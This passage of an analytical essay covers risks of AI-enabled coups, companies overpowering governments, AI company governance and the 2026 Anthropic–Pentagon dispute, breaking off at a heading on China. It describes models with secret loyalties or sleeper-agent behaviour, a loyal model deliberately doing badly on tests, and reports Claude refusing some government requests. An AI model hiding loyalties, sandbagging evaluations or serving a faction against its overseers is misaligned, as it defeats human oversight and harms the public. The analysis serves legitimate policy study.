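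Other analysts disagree about whether to call this a race. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, with little sign of an arms control agreement. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, rejects the label in his subtitle, "The Race That Isn't One". They can both be partly right, since the companies are plainly competing to build the most capable models, but it is much less clear that either superpower is competing for a decisive strategic advantage.

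China's view may be changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Such talk does not establish what China's leaders intend. If they came to fear superintelligence, they would have a strong reason to agree to limits on AI. If no agreement came, they would also have a reason to sabotage an American project they might once have ignored.

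## How a few people in a company or a government could seize power

Dictators have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this need for other people spreads power through every society, including dictatorships, and that advanced AI could end the need. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI to do what earlier plotters needed people to do. The group might be the leaders of an AI company, a head of state and a few loyalists, or some senior military officers.

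### Why plotters have needed other people

Between 1950 and 2010, more than 200 coups succeeded around the world. The most familiar kind is the military coup, in which officers use troops to remove a government. In an executive coup, a head of state who took office legally weakens the courts, the legislature and other checks until they can no longer stop him. Davidson's main example in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) is Venezuela. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020.

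Whether a military coup succeeds depends on what soldiers expect each other to do. *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh that Davidson draws on, argues that few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most back whoever seems to be winning. A tenth of an army can therefore succeed if the rest believe everyone else has already accepted the new leader, even if most prefer the old one. The same logic protects established democracies, because soldiers there expect their comrades to stay loyal to the constitution, so anyone who joined a plot would expect to fail.

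Plotters also need cooperation after they seize power. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back.

Anyone a plotter asks for help might refuse or talk. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 95 percent chance of going along and keeping quiet. If their decisions are independent, the chance that everyone does so is about 8 percent for a plot that needs 50 helpers (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08) and 77 percent for one that needs five. Real helpers influence one another, so their decisions would not be independent. But replacing people with AI could still make a plot more likely to succeed, even if the AI were no cleverer than the people it replaced, because fewer people could refuse or talk.

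### Three ways AI could remove this check

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors, all of which require AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons research and hacking. They estimate that by 2030 one company might be able to run between one and ten billion copies of such a system, each working about five times as many hours as a person. The estimate assumes AI that uses computation as efficiently as the human brain, which may arrive later than 2030.

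The first risk factor is AI that openly obeys whoever leads an institution. A leader could ask for such AI without planning a coup. A company might train the AI systems that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction, because extra ethical rules would slow them down, and these systems would help with things that are legal but dangerous. An army in a hurry might train robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. It is also hard to say what the robots should do in a constitutional crisis, when courts and politicians disagree about what the law is. Today's military systems leave such judgements to human operators, and commanders may not want machines that can refuse orders. But Forethought expects people to examine AI for the army and government closely, so this kind of loyalty is far from inevitable. It would be most likely in a war or another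 emergency.

AI might also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they can act on a hidden goal. In 2025 such deception was easy to discover, and building it into a major model would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Both obstacles shrink if AI does the research. A chief executive could then give the work to obedient AI systems, and the models they produced could pass the hidden loyalty on to later models, including some that the company sold to the army. Detection methods will improve too, and Forethought does not assume that secret loyalties will escape them. Detection depends largely on whether the inspectors have AI about as good as the developer's, and whether the developer lets them see how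 it trained the model.

Finally, a few people might have sole access to the strongest AI. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever had the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and rising costs may leave even fewer companies at the front. Access could also narrow within each company. Employees normally use new models months before the public does, and some use versions with few restrictions. As models become more dangerous, a company has good reasons to limit who can use them, such as keeping hacking tools from criminals, but its chief executive might claim an exemption. If AI takes over the research, most of the employees who now use the best models will no longer need them, so these limits could leave only a handful of executives with access.

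Obedient AI, secret loyalties and exclusive access each make the others more dangerous. Obedient AI inside a company makes it easier to create secret loyalties, and exclusive access makes them harder for anyone else to find. Davidson told AXRP that a loyal minority of military systems might be enough to seize power if the rest did nothing during a crisis.

The evidence for the individual abilities is uneven. Davidson was surprised by how persuasive AI had become, citing a University of Zurich experiment in which AI wrote arguments on Reddit tailored to individual readers. As he remembered it, the AI scored about as well as the best few percent of human commenters. He expects skill in political strategy to come later, because developers can't check whether a political plan would have worked as easily as they can check code. The danger from AI soldiers depends less on this skill, because they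 would need only to fight competently and obey.

A coup also doesn't require AI that people can control. If a leader wrongly believed that an army of robots was loyal to him, he might use it to seize power and later lose that power to the robots. He would probably hold back only if the AI were obviously unreliable.

### How a company could overpower its own government

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a private company might gain this kind of power. Her argument has five steps:

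1. The leading AI companies are now only a few months apart, and their products are fairly interchangeable.
2. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of the same few months becomes a huge gap in capability.
3. People increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for example to find software flaws, catch fraud, filter propaganda or stop drones.
4. If one company's AI is far enough ahead, only that same AI can defend against it.
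5. The company can then supply the police and army with AI that is loyal to the company, or keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the army.

The second step depends on how fast AI progresses. In late 2026, progress is still slow enough that a government could replace the leading company's model with a rival's and lose little.

The third step is already partly true. AI finds weaknesses in important software so quickly that developers have started using AI to repair them. But the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. A defender with somewhat worse AI still has some advantages, because it fully knows its own systems and has the right to disconnect them. Governments can also keep paper records and use people to guard buildings. These measures are expensive and inconvenient, and they work less well against propaganda, since a government can't disconnect its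 citizens. Cotra's fourth step therefore requires a much larger gap between the attacker's AI and the defender's than any that exists today.

Her two endings would also have different requirements. For the company to supply the state with disloyal AI, the government would have to buy most of its AI from one source and fail to discover the disloyalty. Cotra compares the result to a government run by foreign double agents. If the company kept its AI private, outsiders couldn't inspect it, but the company would have to make its own weapons. Davidson's growth calculation suggests that a company probably couldn't outproduce the world, although it would need far less than that to threaten one government. Forethought imagines a company that spends its profits on factories and general-purpose robots, then uses them to make weapons when the government tries to break it up. Such a company could build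 up most of its strength while looking like an ordinary, very successful manufacturer.

States already depend on arms manufacturers, and Davidson knows of none that has staged a coup. He gives two reasons. Soldiers trained by the state and committed to the law have to operate the weapons, and an army buys from several manufacturers, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle. The second would disappear if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, even if many firms built them.

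Companies have had more success against weak foreign governments. Davidson mentions the original "banana republics", where an American fruit company arranged a military coup to protect its business. A closer parallel is Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Russian mercenary company Wagner. In June 2023 he marched his men towards Moscow, but he gave up within about a day. He had thousands of experienced fighters, but the regular army did not join him. By Singh's reasoning, this was because he had not convinced other soldiers that he would win.

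### Who can give orders inside a company

A plot needs particular people who can tell the AI what to do, and owning shares in the company may not give someone that ability. Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, has an unusually elaborate answer to the question of who is in charge. It has five classes of stock:

| Holder | Class | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, acting by majority | F (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the directors whom the trust doesn't choose |
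| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | A | 49.9% of the vote between them |
| Employees other than the founders | E | Votes on limited matters |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | N | A share in the company's value, but normally no vote |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its trustees, who are meant to be independent of the company, include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders keep their 50.1 percent however many of their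 shares they give away. They lose it only after the number of founders in their joint holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to use their special share, it follows the vote of the ordinary shareholders.

On paper, no single person controls Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has one of seven votes in the founders' company, and the founders can't choose a majority of the board. The trust can't dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace directors until it has a board willing to do so. An exemption from some of Nasdaq's usual rules, which Anthropic gets because the trust controls the board, makes the arrangement less independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company has used it to put Amodei's sister Daniela, its president, on the committee that oversees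 nominations and governance.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, concentrates power much more. Elon Musk has a right to about 42 percent of its profits but controls more than 80 percent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). He can therefore replace the board if it tries to restrain him.

Even a well-designed board is a limited safeguard against a coup, because voting on who runs a company doesn't control who can instruct its models at a given moment. Anthropic's trust does not manage daily operations, and directors in any company learn most of what they know about it from its managers. Today, if a board dismissed a chief executive, the staff would stop taking his orders. AI staff loyal to him might keep following them, and the board would need someone else who could change or shut down the models. The share structure is therefore a better check on open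 decisions, such as whether to sell AI to an army, than on a hidden project. It also leaves the final say with fewer than 20 founders, trustees and directors, none of whom the public elected.

### What changes when a head of state controls the AI

A president has legal authority that a company's chief executive lacks, so he might not need to make AI secretly loyal to him. He could say openly that military AI must follow the commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks this would violate the intention of the American Constitution, which limits the president's control over the armed forces, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it, because the framers never considered a robot army. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that the Supreme Court tends to give more weight to the text of a law than to what its drafters intended.

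A head of state already has an army, while a company would have to build one or subvert someone else's. For now, the soldiers are the main obstacle. American troops are strongly opposed to breaking the law, and President Trump met resistance from the military when he wanted its help against protests. Robots that followed a president's orders could clear a protest that soldiers would refuse to clear. Davidson expects a president seizing power this way to use little violence, since he would want people to keep seeing him as legitimate. He could ignore one check on his power after another as everyone came to understand that nobody could stop him. He wouldn't need brilliant strategic advice from AI to do any of this.

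A government can classify a project and prosecute employees who reveal it, which a company cannot do. If the government merged all advanced AI work into one national project, that project might get years ahead of everyone else, and Forethought warns that no outside experts would then be good enough to check its models for hidden loyalties. But a large state project needs money from the legislature and cooperation from several agencies, and replacing an army's soldiers with machines would probably take years of visible purchases. Opponents of a president who wanted to seize power would therefore get some warning, and perhaps a chance to vote the president out first.

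An executive coup could come sooner because it doesn't need robots. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and enforce minor laws against his opponents while leaving his supporters alone. AI could also replace the officials who now delay bad orders, resign or talk to journalists.

Citizens would have less power to resist if the economy no longer needed their work, because strikes would achieve little. Davidson and his co-authors compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments that rely on oil or mineral revenue become less accountable to their taxpayers. A government that raised most of its money from AI companies might similarly have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous. This gradual path is more plausible than a sudden robot coup, because many of the steps can be legal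 and it resembles what has already happened in Venezuela and, to a lesser degree, Hungary.

Senior officers command troops but lack a president's claim to political authority. To seize power, they would still have to persuade the rest of the army to accept them. That could become easier if most personnel relied on the same AI system for advice, because whoever controlled the system could influence what all those personnel believed about each other's loyalties.

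The official a government appoints to run its AI project could also attempt a coup. That official would have as much control over the models as a company's chief executive, and could work under government secrecy. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, such an official overthrows the president who created the project. A government that took over an AI company to prevent a private coup could therefore create the risk of a coup by its own official, unless it also divided control of the AI.

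### Whether a government could stop a company in time

The main objection to Cotra's argument is that governments have police and armies and AI companies don't. A company needs buildings, electricity, chips, bank accounts and employees, all within reach of the state, and officials can act before it has superhuman weapons. One reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely, with the president's administration controlling what companies train their models to do and when they release them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes formal seizure as the extreme end of a range of controls over who holds, uses and releases advanced AI.

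This objection is strong today. No AI company could resist a police raid, and if one tried, the government could buy from its competitors. A company could overpower the state only if officials failed to use their advantage while they still had it. The four main explanations for why they might fail are speed, concealment, dependence and political capture.

Institutions often keep to their usual schedules in emergencies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators did not hold a key meeting on Pfizer's vaccine until almost a month after the company announced its trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have contributed to the delay. The same paper compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

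Suppose a government took two months to notice that a company had become dangerous, a month to agree on what to do and a month to do it. If technology were advancing at ten times its normal pace, the company would make 40 months of ordinary progress in those four months. But a raid on the company might take only a day. Most of the delay would come from noticing and deciding, and a government can shorten both by preparing.

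A company can make an attempt to seize power harder to notice. When Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model might deliberately do badly on tests. Employees are a safeguard as long as people still do the research, since any of them could go to a journalist or a regulator. But a capable model is much easier to hide than a factory, so concealment helps a company that plans to subvert the government's systems more than one that needs factories to build an army.

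Officials might also notice the danger but feel unable to act. If the police, the army and the tax office all ran on one company's models, cutting the company off could disable the government. Seizing the models would help only if they reliably followed the government's instructions. This dependence would grow slowly, through thousands of sensible purchases, and officials might not notice it until they wanted to switch suppliers. A government that bought comparable models from several companies could switch, but a very fast intelligence explosion could leave it with only one good supplier.

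If a company captured a government politically, officials wouldn't want to act against it. A company that brought in huge tax revenues, supported politicians and supplied the government's best technology would have many defenders. It could lobby for rules that hurt its competitors, and ministers who depended on its advice might come to see its interests as the country's. This requires no secret loyalty or superhuman model, so it could begin well before the other three.

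A government might also have no crime to prosecute. The LessWrong post *AI labs wouldn't be convicted of treason or sedition* considers whether American law would stop a company from acquiring the ability to overthrow the government. Under the Constitution, treason means waging war against the United States or helping its enemies. Building something that could defeat the government is not treason if the company never uses it. Officials would have to rely on other powers, such as emergency orders or new legislation, which a company with good lawyers could challenge.

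The replies make the objection weaker when the company is a trusted supplier than when it is openly hostile, but they do not show that a company would win. If several companies have models of similar quality and people still do much of the research, the government should be able to stop an attempted coup. It would be much less able to do so if one company is far ahead, few people inside the company know what it is doing, and the government can't function without it.

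### The East India Company as a test

Amodei has cited the East India Company as a warning about what powerful firms can become. It was one of the few private companies that had a larger army than its own government.

English merchants founded the East India Company under a royal charter in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757, at Plassey in Bengal, about 3,000 of its troops defeated an army of perhaps 50,000. The company won mainly because it had made a secret agreement with one of the opposing commanders, Mir Jafar, who held back his men and became the new ruler. Eight years later, the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. By about 1803 it had roughly 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British Army by a common estimate.

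The East India Company never turned its army on Britain. Most of its soldiers were Indian recruits months away from London by sea, and the Royal Navy controlled the route. The company's directors and officers had families, property and reputations in Britain. The company also needed Parliament to renew its charter and, when it ran short of money in 1772, to lend it £1.4 million. In return, Parliament passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which gave the government some oversight of the company's rule in India. A stronger law in 1784 put the company's political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. In 1858, Parliament transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown.

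The East India Company's history supports the view that a state can subdue even a heavily armed company, but only slowly. Parliament passed the first serious law to control the company 16 years after the Battle of Plassey, and the Crown took over 101 years after the battle. The company's influence in Parliament explains part of the delay. Many members owned its stock, and some of its former employees bought their way into the House of Commons. When Charles James Fox proposed in 1783 to hand control of the company to commissioners, the company campaigned against the bill. King George III pressed the House of Lords to reject it, then dismissed Fox's government. Parliament passed a milder law in 1784.

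The delay mostly harmed people who had no vote in Britain. A famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million people by most estimates, while the East India Company kept collecting taxes. An AI company could similarly obey its own government and still have great power over a weaker country.

Distance and soldiers' ability to refuse orders helped protect Britain from the East India Company, but they might not protect a government from an AI company. The East India Company's army was on the other side of the world, while an AI supplier's models would already be running inside the government's own offices and weapons. In 1857 many of the Indian troops in the East India Company's Bengal army mutinied, starting the rebellion that led Parliament to end the company's rule the following year. An army of AI systems loyal to its company would not mutiny.

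## How much control governments have over AI companies

A government may want to stop buying from an AI company, stop it from selling to others, find out what its models can do, or make it build something it objects to. These require different powers. Police can close a company's offices, for example, but they cannot by themselves make its staff train a different model. It is therefore too simple to say that states can always command the companies within their borders. During 2026 the American government attempted or threatened each of these four actions, with very different results.

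### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the relationship went well for most of two years. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In March 2025 it started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. In July it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

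Under its terms with Anthropic, the Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. Once it had handed over a model, the company could not change it, switch it off or see what officials asked it to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei explained in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that lawmakers did not foresee, so a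 use could be lawful and still harm democracy. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, not "unelected tech executives." Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Commanders would understandably not accept that during an attack.

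The disagreement was more about who could rule out a plan than about any immediate plan. During the war with Iran, the US military said that people make the final decisions when it uses AI, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat as essential a company he was also threatening to label a risk.

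Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so his order, taken literally, might have cut Anthropic off from the chips it needs. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a new contract.

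Anthropic expected the measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so the government could do far more damage by frightening Anthropic's other customers than by cancelling its own contract.

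### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism. She also found that the government had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Officials had tolerated Anthropic's restrictions for two years and raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. Their entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth announced the decision.

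Lin also held that Section 3252, the law in her case, did not apply. It concerns the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Anthropic had openly negotiated over a contract. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. That case depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which is worded more broadly and covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that someone can manipulate a product without any bad motive, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. By this reading, Anthropic manipulated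 Claude when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks.

| Government measure | What it did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Told all of them to stop using Anthropic's products | Judge Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | Banned all business with Anthropic | Judge Lin struck it down |
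| Designation under Section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's national security systems | Judge Lin struck it down |
| Designation under FASCSA | Excludes Anthropic from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Both rulings can stand because the two laws differ, but the judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin said it acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas said the Pentagon excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term. There is good evidence for both explanations. Hegseth had set a deadline for accepting the term, so the refusal clearly mattered. But a failed negotiation does not explain why he tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, or why he dwelt on the company's "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling" in his announcement.

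The courts also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw no emergency that excused the lack of a hearing. The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war. In September its majority again pointed to the war with Iran, which had begun within days of the dispute. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises this reasoning in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) because the government kept using Claude Gov and working with Anthropic after calling it a risk.

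Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a national security threat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the Pentagon could also call a logistics company a supply chain risk for refusing to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection.

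### Whether a supplier can control a model it has handed over

The most important disagreement for other AI companies was over the technical question of whether Anthropic could tamper with the models it supplied to the Pentagon. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government later dropped this claim because it had no evidence that Anthropic could reach a model running on Pentagon systems. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivering it.

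This is the fear of secret loyalties applied to a real supplier. Lin answered that the same danger exists with any AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other such models. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before using it. Lin's reasoning supports testing every supplier carefully, but gives little reason to single out Anthropic.

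Katsas thought the Pentagon might reasonably fear that a weapon system relying on Claude would fail to engage a target. Anthropic had strong views about how the military should use AI and could train Claude to reflect them. Claude had already refused some requests from government users, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation.

Katsas's examples are weak. The best-documented refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the ban, Amodei also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to how Claude was used in the overseas operation. But Katsas's general point holds whatever one thinks of Anthropic, because the supplier still trains the model even if it cannot access the customer's copy. It is easier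 to test whether a model refuses ordinary requests than how it will behave in a rare crisis.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider the ruling. The company's main argument is that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the president's administration. In early December the court had not yet said whether it would.

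### Punishing a company and replacing it

The dispute shows that a government can exclude an AI company and hurt it badly. It is much weaker evidence that a government can make a company do what it wants. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did, so no court has decided whether the act could force a company to drop its restrictions. Even a ruling for the government might have limited value, because if the military needed a model trained for autonomous weapons, it would depend on the skill of engineers who objected to the work and could resign.

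The government also had trouble doing without Anthropic. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk. In April, Amodei discussed Anthropic's new Mythos model with senior White House officials. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and NASA began using it, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. Mythos was hard to give up because it was good at finding software flaws.

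But this does not prove that Anthropic was irreplaceable, because armed forces take months to remove any widely used software, especially during a war, and Trump's order allowed for that delay. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. With several comparable models on the market, the government could replace Claude, though with some delay and disruption.

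Anthropic also survived, and investors valued it at more than $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November. Lin's temporary order had blocked the broadest measures since 26 March, so this valuation doesn't show that a government ban does little harm to a successful AI company. Anthropic said in September that the designation had still cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company without independent courts to protect it would have been in much greater danger.

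### Stopping a release

The government had more success getting a company to stop doing something. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 to comply with an export control directive. At the end of the month, the company said it had taken steps to resolve officials' safety concerns and the government had cleared it to restore access.

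Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's contract in February, but four months later it obeyed a halt ordered under export controls. Its compliance is the clearest evidence for the view that states can command AI companies. Anthropic could legally turn down the contract, but it would have broken the law by defying an export control. Complying also required much less of its engineers, who only had to withdraw a product.

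Officials can sometimes get a similar result without an order. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. A company has good reason to agree to such a request if it expects officials to have power over its next release.

Control over sales would not be enough to prevent the dangers that worry Cotra and Davidson. Cutting off a model's customers does not by itself stop the company from using the model for its own research, which matters most in an intelligence explosion. To stop that use, the government would have to know what the company was running in its data centres and be able to turn it off.

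### Government stakes in AI companies

Governments can also influence a company by owning part of it. In August 2025 the American government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Avcioglu adds that the Trump administration has taken stakes in IBM and in firms that work on quantum technology and critical minerals. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5 percent of its shares, then worth about $42.6 billion, as part of a plan in which other leading AI companies would do the same. The plan was modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth. It might require an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether the other companies would agree.

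Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described government stakes in AI companies as a way to give the public a share of the profits from AI. Trump has called such stakes "a beautiful thing". Neither description has much to do with control. If the government held 5 percent of Anthropic's ordinary shares, it would have about 2.5 percent of the votes on most matters, because the founders' special share carries just over half of those votes. The government would have no direct say in how the company trained its models or who could use them.

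Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation has already begun. He thinks it usually starts with government shareholdings, subsidies, large public contracts, export controls and control over computing power, rather than with a government seizing a company, and he sees versions of this in India, Europe, the Gulf states and the United States. In India, for example, the government may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. These measures fall well short of nationalisation if the term means effective state control, but several of them together could leave a company with little freedom to refuse a government request.

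Owning a stake in an AI company can also weaken a government's control over it. Kalash warns that the government may become less willing to investigate the company, break it up or hold it liable for harm. A new safety rule that lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth would reduce a government holding worth $42.6 billion by more than $4 billion. Kalash proposes putting the shares in a separate fund with limited voting rights or none. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but the shares would then give the government almost no control.

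### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and later reports). The name follows an executive order of the same day that told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Anthropic signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's designation as a national security risk.

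The accord sets out four layers of oversight, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
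4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

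These commitments are real, but the companies will largely decide what they mean. The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to work out the standards themselves. The accord creates no new law, so a company that missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure, though that displeasure may be a serious threat given the treatment of Anthropic.

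The board committees are only as independent as the boards, and at SpaceX Elon Musk can replace the directors. The accord's controls also mostly target models that help with attacks or misbehave on their own. An auditor checking for these problems might never ask who inside the company could give an obedient model dangerous orders. Outside auditors would still be useful against a secret project if companies let them examine unreleased models, because the government now relies largely on companies to tell it what those models can do.

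### The request to pause cryptography research

This reliance became obvious in early December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had each used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, private messages and military communications secret. They reported their findings to the government.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their AI cryptography research. heise online's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request to confine such work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. A British official confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery but said it posed no immediate danger.

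The companies replied in a joint statement on 5 December, which was unusual because Amodei and Altman are rivals. They said they were working closely with the government on what to disclose and when, but that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They appeared to be continuing their work, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

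The NSA had made a request, not issued an order, so this was not defiance. The government might have had the legal power to go further, and it may have held back because it needed the companies' help. If they stopped reporting weaknesses, the NSA would lose early warning of flaws in its own country's codes. The companies' argument is also reasonable, since American researchers may not be the only ones to find these flaws. But it is an argument for private firms to continue research that could expose military secrets, and in this case they appear to have made that decision themselves.

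### The Party and China's AI companies

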